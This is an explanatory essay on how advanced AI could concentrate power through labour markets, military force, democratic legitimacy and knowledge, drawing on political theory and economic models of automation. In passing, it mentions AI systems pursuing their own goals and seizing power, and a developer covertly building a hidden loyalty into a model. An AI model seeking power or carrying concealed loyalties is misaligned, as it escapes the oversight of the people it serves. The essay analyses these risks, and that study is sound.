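# How advanced AI could concentrate power: work, military force, democratic legitimacy and knowledge

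## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power, and what keeps power spread out today?

AI-driven power concentration is a shift of control over collective decisions towards fewer people, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work that used to need many. Economies, armies and governments depend on the labour and goodwill of very large numbers of people, who can strike, desert, vote against the government or stop believing what it tells them. Some researchers think advanced AI could let a small group get the same work done without them. Sceptics expect competition between AI companies, existing law or the limits of the technology to keep power roughly as spread out as it is now. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people working on the problem at a few dozen, with fewer still working on it full time.

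AI could concentrate power through four channels: the labour market, military force, the legitimacy of elected government, and the production and control of knowledge. Legitimacy here means the belief of citizens and officials that a government has a right to their obedience.

### Power, and extreme power concentration

The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) defines power in the most general sense as the capacity to bring about significant effects. Social scientists mostly study a narrower kind, the power some people hold over others. In his four-volume history *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann similarly distinguishes collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people exercise over others. Most relationships involve both, as when workers and employers fight over wages but also need each other to earn a living.

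Much of the concern about AI is that a society could gain collective power while ordinary people lose any say over what it does. With very capable AI, such a society might cure more diseases and produce far more goods. 80,000 Hours grants that most people in it could live better than the very richest do today, provided that those in charge allowed it.

Power over others can also be more or less visible. Lukes begins with open conflict, in which one side wins. The political scientist Robert Dahl and his colleagues studied this kind of power in New Haven. They examined whether a supposed ruling elite regularly got its way on key issues, and concluded that different groups won on different ones. Critics replied that a group can also win by keeping a grievance off the agenda. Lukes describes a further possibility, in which the powerful shape what other people want, so conflict never arises. This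 is very hard to study because free agreement and manufactured agreement look alike from outside. If people came to rely on AI systems for news and advice, counting who wins votes could therefore miss much of the power those systems might give their owners.

Every society has some concentration of power. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, try to mark off the extreme end. They define power, after the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration then has three parts:

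- AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power.
- That actor uses the power to disempower a majority of people severely.
- The disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that the new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Each part of the definition rules out some cases. A company that makes enormous profits from AI, but whose customers can still leave and whose profits a legislature can still tax, has acquired power but meets no other part of the definition. A ruler who uses AI to crush dissent in one country has gone further, but pressure from a neighbouring country or a split in his own circle could still bring him down. Stead and Hobbs also write of global disempowerment, so events in a single country may not qualify. 80,000 Hours sets a similar bar and treats a successful coup as only a step on the way, because no single institution today,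 not even the strongest government, makes all the important decisions.

Entrenchment is hard to study because whether anyone could reverse a given order is a forecast, and events would confirm it too late for the knowledge to be of much use. Most of the evidence that researchers can collect therefore bears on acquisition and disempowerment. The case for permanence rests on reasoning about which of today's checks on power would still work.

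### Four sources of power, four channels

Mann holds that societies form around four sources of power, each partly independent of the others. In his account, economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature, and ideological power from the need for meaning, shared norms and ritual. Domhoff, a scholar of the American power structure, summarises Mann's scheme in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. He describes military power as organised physical violence and political power as the regulation of a territory.

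Mann treats military power as separate from the state, though many theorists treat it as part of the state. Domhoff lists Mann's historical reasons: the earliest states had little or no military capability, most later ones did not control all the armed forces on their territory, some armies conquered land without any state directing them, and even an official army is usually separate from the rest of the state, which makes military coups possible. The separation matters for AI because a government could lose control of automated weapons while its ministries and courts kept working as before.

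The sources match the four channels fairly well.

| Channel | Mann's source | Whose cooperation the powerful need today | How those people can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Economic | Workers, customers, taxpayers | Strikes, resignations, boycotts |
| Military force | Military | Soldiers and police | Defection, meaning refusal to carry out a ruler's orders |
| Legitimacy of elected government | Political | Voters, officials, judges | Votes, delay, rulings against the government |
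| Knowledge | Ideological, in part | Scientists, journalists, teachers, audiences | Dissent, leaks, disbelief |

Knowledge fits Mann's scheme less neatly because the word covers two things. One is shaping what people believe, which is close to what Mann means by ideological power. The other is making new science and technology, which is harder to place. Mann thinks science has enormously increased what human groups can do together but carries very little distributive power, because scientists put their work at the service of others. In his example, scientists invented nuclear power, but holders of economic, political and military power took charge of it. Mann admits that this complicates his model.

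AI could concentrate control of new knowledge if one company or government owned the systems that made the discoveries. The owner would have each new technique from the start, without relying on researchers who might publish it, take it to a rival or decline to work on it. This is a conjecture about future systems, and it depends on how exclusive access turns out to be.

Power gained through one channel can also strengthen the others. Domhoff argues that organisations can turn any kind of power into any other, as when money buys political influence or an army overthrows a government. Mann likewise denies that a single source of power can determine the overall structure of a society, and he calls the four sources ideal types that never exist in pure form (Mann 2012, *Globalizations*). So although the table lists mechanisms separately, a real case would usually involve several at once.

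### The need for cooperation

The idea behind all four channels appears in *Of the First Principles of Government*, an essay by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume wondered how a few people manage to govern so many. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, since there are more of them, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". He thought this applied even to the harshest despot. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards, the mamelukes or the praetorians, as men who held opinions.

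Hume argued that fear can add to a tyrant's existing authority but cannot create it. He reasoned that one man's bodily strength reaches only a short way, so any further power must come from other people's belief that he is entitled to it, or from each person's guess that the others believe so.

The argument tacitly assumes that force consists of people, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt saw how important that assumption was. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) listed a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years among the developments that had overturned old truths about war and politics. In a passage from her essay *On Violence*, reprinted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she wrote that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs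 a secret police and its informers. Only robot soldiers could change this, she argued, by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The forecast of a few years was badly wrong, and armies still consist mainly of people more than half a century later, but her reasoning doesn't depend on the date.

Stead and Hobbs extend the point from soldiers to everyone else, which they call human redundancy. People have kept a stake in the institutions they live under because those institutions needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation in government. If AI systems did most of that work, each form of leverage would weaken. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone attempting something that large must persuade many people that it is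 at least acceptable.

Leaders have also depended on a much smaller group of people who are well placed to remove them. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads on boards and senior executives. Stead and Hobbs think that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace this inner circle. That could happen without the wider population becoming redundant, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a government might still need millions of taxpayers after its leader had stopped needing generals.

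The historical evidence that being needed gives people leverage is mixed. Mann's account of the early twentieth century supports the idea for the advanced countries, where the masses entered politics as they gathered in cities and factories, served in conscript armies and joined mass parties. But he adds that in the colonies, whose rulers also used local labour, the masses were only beginning to become politically active. Domhoff notes that for much of Western history the classes without property found it very hard to organise, and that medieval lords dominated their peasants quite successfully while living off their work. Being needed gives people something to withhold, but their ability to withhold it together has varied with law, geography, communication and the willingness of soldiers to shoot.

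Citizens who no longer earned much might still keep the vote and their other political rights for a long time. Hume observed that a government can last for ages even when the balance of power does not match the balance of property, because people are attached to their old institutions. That attachment would protect citizens only as long as those who control force share it, or need the help of others who do.

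Besides the need for cooperation, competition and time keep power in check. Rival states and companies have often unseated complacent leaders, leaders die, and a society's values change between generations. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could weaken these limits too, if one actor could use its lead in AI to extend that lead, or if AI systems preserved a leader's values after his death. Both would require more capable AI than replacing workers would.

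### Who gains, and how fast

The same channel could give power to different people or states. Automated military force could serve a president who wants to stay in office unlawfully, a general, a foreign state that had hacked the weapons, or the head of the company that made them. Writers on the subject mostly consider the head of an AI company, the head of a government, and a state that comes to dominate other states. Which remedies would help depends on who is seizing power. 80,000 Hours points out that tighter government oversight of AI companies would make a seizure of power by a company harder but could make one by officials easier.

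Power could also concentrate at different speeds, either suddenly, as in an AI-enabled coup, or by a slow drift that nobody recognises as a seizure. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which works on the problem, described the drift in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, Americans still hold elections, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape the information everybody else receives. Qureshi, who interviewed her, reports that she also doubts that checks and balances which evolved over centuries to work at human speed would work at AI speed. The drift may not need oligarchs who intend it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humans could lose influence even if every AI system followed its instructions.

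Mann distinguishes authoritative power, which works by command, from diffused power, which spreads without anyone commanding it. Armies and states work mostly by command, so power over them can change hands in a day. Markets and beliefs constrain people without orders, and Mann describes economic change as slow, cumulative and eventually profound. One would therefore expect sudden seizures of power to come through the military and gradual shifts to come through the labour market, although a fast enough advance in AI could blur this difference.

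Most of this literature assumes that AI does what its operators want, in order to set aside the separate danger that AI systems pursue their own goals and take power for themselves. 80,000 Hours ranks that danger as the most pressing problem of all. If the assumption is wrong, the would-be ruler loses along with everyone else, and 80,000 Hours notes that doubts about the loyalty of AI systems might even deter people from using them to seize power. It is also unclear who counts as the operator, because the developer that trains a system and the army or ministry that uses it may want different things. A developer could in principle build in a loyalty that the user never discovers.

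### How concentrated power is now

Power is already very unequal. According to figures 80,000 Hours gathered around September 2025, over 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day, the three richest men together held around $1 trillion, and almost six billion people lived in countries without free and fair elections. The same figures show that the world is far from the extreme case. Over two billion people lived in electoral democracies, global income inequality was falling, no country earned more than about a quarter of world output, and no company earned as much as 1%.

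AI systems could do a growing part of skilled work by late 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions.

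The hardware supply for such systems is far more concentrated than income. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. But Nvidia relies on TSMC to make the chips it designs, and the three cloud companies compete with one another for customers, so each company's position still depends on firms it does not control.

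## Would automating work move income and ownership to a few people?

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers rather than to owners of things such as land, machines and shares in companies. In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it had been about 60% for many hundreds of years. Most people have little to sell except their work, so if AI pushed the labour share down sharply, income would move towards whoever owned the machines. How much income moved, and to how many people, would depend on how well machines can replace workers, how quickly the number of machines grows, and who owns them.

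### How automation changes the labour share

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe two opposing effects when machines take over a task. The people who did it must now compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But production also becomes cheaper and total output grows, which raises the value of the work people still do. If a country has plenty of machines, the second effect is usually larger at first. It weakens as fewer tasks remain for people, and beyond some point further automation lowers wages.

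Past innovations have usually created new kinds of jobs, and many economists expect AI to do the same. Korinek and Suh doubt that this protects workers in the long run. They argue that new jobs mostly recombine small units of existing work, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, which consists of drafting, reading and judging. If machines can already do all three, they can do the new job too.

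How the labour share responds to a growing stock of machines depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 0.7% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.7. Economists often assume that this number stays constant. Let *a* be capital's share of income at the start, *k* the number of times by which capital per worker has grown, and σ the elasticity. The new capital share is then

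capital share = a·k^((σ−1)/σ) ÷ [a·k^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]

Suppose an economy starts with equal amounts of capital and labour and a capital share of 40%, and capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.7, the exponent is about −0.43, and 10 raised to that power is about 0.37. The capital share falls to 0.149 ÷ 0.749, or about 20%. If the elasticity is 1.5, the exponent is one third, and 10 raised to that power is about 2.15. The capital share rises to 0.862 ÷ 1.462, or about 59%. The same assumptions also give total output and the earnings of capital and labour, if output starts at 100.

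| | Start | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 40% | 20% | 59% |
| Total output | 100 | 196 | 312 |
| Income of workers | 60 | 157 | 128 |
| Income of owners | 40 | 39 | 184 |

Workers earn more than twice as much as before in both cases, so wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. With the low elasticity, owners have ten times as many machines but earn slightly less from them, because machines are so plentiful relative to the people who operate them. With the high elasticity, owners' income more than quadruples. The gap between owners' and workers' incomes matters for power because how much influence people can buy in politics, the media or the law depends on how much they have relative to others.

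Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found low substitutability to be robust, at least for the United States. They add that among countries using the best available technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Both points count against the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich have long been able to accumulate capital without driving down its returns. The economist Matthew Rognlie raised a further problem for Piketty. As Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity of substitution* explains, firms must spend part of their investment on replacing worn-out machines, so the elasticity that matters for Piketty's argument is lower than the one economists usually measure.

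These estimates come from a world in which machines needed people to run them. They may say little about one in which machines don't.

### When machines can do most tasks

Korinek and Suh try to model that world. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them. They assume that people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a limit that rises every year, roughly as computing power grows. The tasks are complements, which means the economy needs some of each and a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

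While the share of tasks that machines can do is below a threshold, people specialise in the rest, and their scarcity keeps wages high. The threshold depends on how much capital there is. If the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is ten elevenths. Beyond the threshold, people work on the same tasks as machines and earn what a machine would earn for doing them. This happens even if the tasks are very poor substitutes for one another, so a low historical elasticity of substitution is less reassuring than it seems.

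Wages can fall abruptly. In their example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and drop by about 85% soon afterwards. Workers' own pay would give them little warning of the drop.

The paper then runs four simulations. Two of them involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can.

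| Scenario | Assumption | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise almost in step |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output eventually grows by 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | Wages collapse after about three years |
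| Bout of automation | A burst of automation, followed by a long tail of tasks that stay human | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine as capital catches up |

Wages in these simulations depend on how fast tasks are automated relative to how fast new machines are built. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing in the long run unless the tasks left to people shrink faster than about 18% a year. Above that speed, the labour share tends towards zero. The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, because the parameter values are illustrative, but the business-as-usual case is far below it, and in this model long-run wage growth ends only if AI progress is unusually fast.

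When wages collapse in the model, they fall to what a machine earns for the same work, not to zero, while total output rises sharply. The model has only one representative household, which owns all the capital, supplies all the labour and gets richer in every scenario. The simulations therefore show how income splits between work and ownership, but not how many people would end up worse off, which depends on who owns the capital.

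### Who owns the machines

Each person has one working body and about the same number of hours in a day, but there is no comparable limit on how many machines a person can own. Trammell and Patel compare inequality in income and wealth using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

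If capital took all income and everybody's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect more inequality than that, because some kinds of wealth would earn much higher returns than others. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots. Companies would gain most, especially young private companies built around AI, whose shares small investors mostly can't buy. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

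They argue that inequality would then reinforce itself. The rich tend to save more and to earn higher returns, partly because large investors can afford better advice and get into private deals. In the past, the growth of capital lowered returns and raised wages, which limited this process. That limit would disappear once capital no longer needed workers. Entrepreneurs have also made new fortunes in each generation, changing who is wealthy, but this would end if AI systems did the inventing and founded the companies. Most wealth would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived and saved the most afterwards, or to their heirs. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

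Income gaps between countries could widen too. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and combining them with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect that if labour no longer mattered, income per person would stay roughly proportional to each country's starting capital.

All of this explicitly describes what would happen without heavy redistribution. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi complains that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. The argument here depends heavily on one assumption, that whoever controls the courts and the police will keep enforcing shareholders' claims for generations after most voters have stopped benefiting from them. If they stop, ownership may matter much less than the argument supposes, and power may lie with whoever can seize the machines.

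### Why labour might keep a larger share

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could make it easy enough to replace workers with machines that capital's share of income rises, but he disputes that it would reach 100%. Unless workers become perfectly replaceable in everything, a 100% share would require capital to grow without limit. That could happen only if the return on one more machine stayed above what investors demand, no matter how many machines already existed.

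Investors demand a return that covers the value their machines lose. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because next year's model is better, and savers want another 3% for waiting, each new machine must earn at least 33% a year. Albrecht points out that the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines obsolete. If land, energy or anything else becomes scarce, returns on further machines fall and accumulation stops.

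This seems like a good objection to the claim that labour's share will vanish, but it is a much weaker one to the claim that power will concentrate. In Albrecht's own middle scenario, the capital share could still reach 50%, 60% or even 70%, a change he calls transformative. If owners received 70% of income, society would be far more unequal than it is today unless ownership also spread.

The other main reply is that people will spend more on goods and services they value partly because a human provided them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Imas predicts this shift to a "relational sector" in *What will be scarce?* and compares it to the shift away from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food got cheaper, people spent the savings on manufactured goods and then services, and workers moved into those industries.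 Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75% of such shifts to people becoming richer and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. When the experimenters said that only one copy of a print existed, rather than many, people valued the human-made print 44% more but the AI-generated one only 21% more. That supports the idea that people see AI products as endlessly reproducible. But bids on art prints are limited evidence about spending across a whole economy, and Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs people would pay extra to keep human.

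Trammell answered this line of argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He grants that if people eventually tire of everything machines can make, and the supply of human labour stays fixed, even a mild taste for human services could drive labour's share of income up towards 100%. He then gives several reasons why it probably wouldn't. Land, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products will also stay scarce. Enjoying a human performance also takes time, and people would give up more by spending an evening that way if machines offered much better alternatives.

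His main reason is that inventors keep finding new things for capital to do. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still account for almost none of the economy, because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and phones. Likewise, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, although nobody else can legally make it.

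The Mongolian case is less decisive than it looks, because the new goods that displaced singing also took a great deal of human labour to make. Trammell acknowledges that this was the main reason the labour share held up, and that it is unclear whether being human will still be worth much once it is the only advantage people have. He also points out that a few star entertainers earning enormous sums could keep the labour share fairly high without raising a typical worker's income. Korinek and Suh find a similar result in a variant of their model with workers of different skill, in which a shrinking group of superstars earns ever higher wages while most people's labour loses its value.

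Albrecht argues that machines won't multiply forever, partly because land is scarce. But the rent from scarce land goes to landowners, who are also a minority, and Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource makes workers worse off. When such a resource receives 10% of output in their otherwise benign business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources now receive only around 5% of world income.

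The economists disagree less than the headlines of their essays suggest. Albrecht finds a substantial rise in capital's share of income plausible, and Imas says that labour's share may well shrink. Both reject the idea that labour's share would fall to zero, but power could become much more concentrated without that happening.

### Which owners would gain

Owners of capital fall into different groups. The money customers pay for AI passes along a supply chain of model developers, cloud companies that rent out computers, and chip makers.

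Some 2026 revenue figures give a sense of scale, though none is audited and revenue is not profit. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI was approaching $70 billion a year. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annual pace above $65 billion at the end of July in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that the chip designer took in $96.2 billion in a single quarter. At that rate, Nvidia's annual revenue would be almost three times that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

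Chips may not keep this lead. Korinek and Suh expect computing hardware to earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, which may take a long time, and then to earn the same returns as other capital. That adjustment was still under way in mid-2026. Patel said in his interview that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. He attributed this to smarter models, which make each hour of computing more valuable.

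How much model developers gain depends on whether competitors can force down their prices. In 2025, the economist Jason Furman described the leading edge of AI as fiercely competitive, and the economics blogger Noah Smith suspected that AI might turn out like solar power or airlines, which are vital industries with thin profit margins. By 2026 Smith was less sure. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, he argued that coding agents had let Anthropic and OpenAI pull ahead of rivals such as Meta and xAI, and that cybersecurity could protect their profits. If attackers use the best model available, defenders need one at least as good, so neither side can settle for a cheaper model. He thinks the same could happen in financial trading, litigation and advertising.

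Forethought's essay gives a reason to take this seriously, since it lists hacking, legal services and marketing among the things people value by comparison with what their rivals have. Such products may stay expensive even when they are plentiful. But Smith's argument also needs the best model to be clearly better than the next few, and he concedes that Google and Chinese companies could close the gap if progress slows. If they do, or if open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, stay close behind, defenders could choose among several models.

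AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, expects the big established technology companies to gain in either case. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argued that cloud companies profit because every developer depends on them, and that they would gain from the boom in data centres even if AI disappointed. Big companies also hold stakes in the developers, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. The report also claimed that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. The revenue figures above make that claim hard to defend, but they don't undermine the argument about cloud companies, because developers spend much of their revenue on computing.

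If competition held margins down at every stage, most of the gains would go to customers, which would spread them far more widely, though not evenly. Many customers are companies, and what they save on wages goes to their shareholders unless competitors force them to cut prices.

### What the job figures can tell us so far

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Their 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to compare workers by age and by how much of their occupation's work AI could do. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no sign of mass job losses across the economy, but it found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

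AI taking over the routine work that companies used to give beginners could explain a gap of this kind, but so could other changes. Employers in software and similar fields may have hired too many people during the pandemic, or cut back on junior staff when borrowing became expensive, and either would affect many of the same occupations. Comparing workers within one company removes shocks that hit all of its staff equally, but not those that fall mainly on new recruits. The gap is also relative, so it could grow because exposed jobs shrank or because other jobs expanded, and these would affect the labour share very differently.

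Workers can lose out even when the employment rate is high. Imas told Patel that the employment rate of prime-age Americans in 2026 was the highest ever apart from the peak around 2000. But "prime-age" usually means 25 to 54, so the figure leaves out most of the group in which the Stanford economists found the gap. Employment rates also don't measure pay. Imas said that when American telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, the operators found other work, but at lower wages.

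AI adoption is still partial. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) draw on a US Census Bureau question about whether firms use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that large companies are moving faster than small ones. If that continued, the early gains would tend to go to shareholders of companies that were already big.

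These studies show that AI may be changing who gets hired and that companies are steadily adopting it, but none of them measures concentration. Detecting a shift of income from work to ownership would require data on the labour share, and economists don't even agree on its recent past. Some think it has been falling for decades, while Imas pointed to work by Atkinson that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant. Even a clear fall wouldn't show whether the income went to millions of pension savers or to a few founders. And if Korinek and Suh are right that wages can keep climbing until shortly before they collapse, good employment figures in 2026 are weak evidence about what would happen under much more capable AI.

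### Taxes, shared ownership and competition law

Trammell and Patel want a highly progressive tax on capital, adopted worldwide. They think democracies would find redistribution easier in an automated economy, since they would no longer need to let people keep large rewards for hard work. The harder problem is that investors can put their money elsewhere. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all their new money into a lower-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as the higher-tax country in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes one year. By then, the low-tax country might be too powerful for anyone to sanction.

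Albrecht raises an objection that would apply even if every country took part. Suppose savers refuse to invest unless they keep 5% a year. If the government takes a fifth of their returns, firms must pay 6.25% to leave savers with 5%. Firms then use fewer machines and workers produce less, so workers bear the tax through lower wages while owners still keep 5%.

How much this matters probably depends on how far automation has gone. Albrecht's reasoning holds while workers need machines to be productive. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, the wage is the same however many machines there are, so a tax that reduced the number of machines would slow growth without cutting wages. Trammell and Patel accept that slower growth would be a loss, and a larger one than today. A government might therefore do best to rely on other taxes during the transition. It could tax land, which can't move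 or disappear, but natural resources earn only around 5% of income, so this couldn't fund much redistribution. It could also tax consumption at a flat rate and pay the money back to everyone in equal sums. Trammell and Patel say this wouldn't discourage saving, but also wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated.

So taxes could leave everyone with a good income while a few people still decided what to build and where to invest. Spreading ownership would address this more directly. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps starting with a grant at birth. They think an inheritance tax would discourage saving less than other taxes would, because around half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend. They also suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money, and pushing companies to sell shares to the public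 while they are still growing fast. Owning shares wouldn't necessarily give people much say, though, because most small investors hold shares through funds, and the fund managers usually cast the votes.

A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that if it reserves enough of them, wages can keep growing even after machines could do every job. Slowing automation could also bring workers large gains, but society would give up a growing part of its potential output, and a country that slowed automation alone would fall behind others. Such choices require voters to have real influence over policy, and that influence may weaken if governments stop depending on voters' work.

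Competition law can stop a handful of companies from keeping the profits of AI for themselves, and AI Now Institute is encouraged by the US Justice Department's success in proving that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising. But the search ruling came in August 2024, almost four years after the department filed the case, which is a long time in an industry that changes as fast as AI. Even perfect competition between AI companies would mostly affect how owners and customers divide the gains. If machines could do nearly all the work, the owners of a hundred competing companies would together still collect most of the income, though any one of them would find it much harder to dominate the rest.

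## Would citizens lose political leverage if the state no longer needed their work and taxes?

Taxes on capital and grants of shares would help people without paid work only if governments still had reasons to act on their behalf. Two theories of government suggest those reasons could weaken. One holds that elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared revolt, and the other that rulers look after the people who keep them in office. Scholars developed both theories to explain past governments, so applying them to AI goes beyond the evidence for them.

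### Why elites shared power

Britain extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and the tax system became much more progressive. The ruling elite had a lot to lose from these reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elite agreed to extend the vote because they feared a revolution and promises alone would not have prevented one.

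In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds but destroys part of the country's wealth, so the poor consider it only in periods that favour them. When such a period arrives, the rich can either pay the poor off temporarily or give them the vote, which lets the poor majority set the taxes. Paying them off costs the rich less in the long run because they can stop once the danger has passed, but the poor know this too.

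Suppose the rich can pay the poor at most 10 a year, and revolt is a real danger in one year out of ten. Without the vote, the poor are paid only when revolt threatens, so they can expect 10 this year and an average of about 1 a year after that. With the vote, they would get 10 every year. If they would rather revolt than accept the payments without the vote, only the vote will keep the peace. If revolt were a danger in nine years out of ten, later payments would average about 9 a year, and the rich could probably keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore conclude that a frequent threat of revolt makes votes for the poor less likely. They point to nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time and set up a welfare state.

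If automated surveillance and policing made revolt hopeless every year, the rich in this model would neither pay nor share power. The online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that strikes would also lose force if production hardly needed workers, because they would do little harm to employers and governments.

But the model only explains how people win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away again, reasoning that excluding people is difficult once they have formed political parties. Their model therefore applies most directly to countries that aren't yet democracies. It leaves out the question that matters for existing democracies, which is whether AI would make it much easier to take the vote away.

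Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the fear of revolt contributed to the spread of voting rights. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, after which Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms. But elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because one faction wanted new voters on its side, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

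Later statistical work complicates this picture, finding that countries with very unequal land ownership have been less likely to democratise, while countries with unequal incomes have been more likely to. The income finding would make sense if newly rich groups wanted democracy to protect them from the state. On that account, democracy has depended less on the threat posed by the poor and more on new groups getting rich, which might also stop under full automation.

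### The people a ruler must keep loyal

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) assume that leaders want to stay in office. In a theory they developed with Siverson and Morrow, every leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose support is essential to remaining in power. This may be a few generals and colonels in a military regime, or roughly half of the voters in a democracy. Leaders keep their coalition loyal with private rewards, such as lucrative contracts, and with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water or a free press. The more backers a leader needs, the more it costs to reward them all privately.

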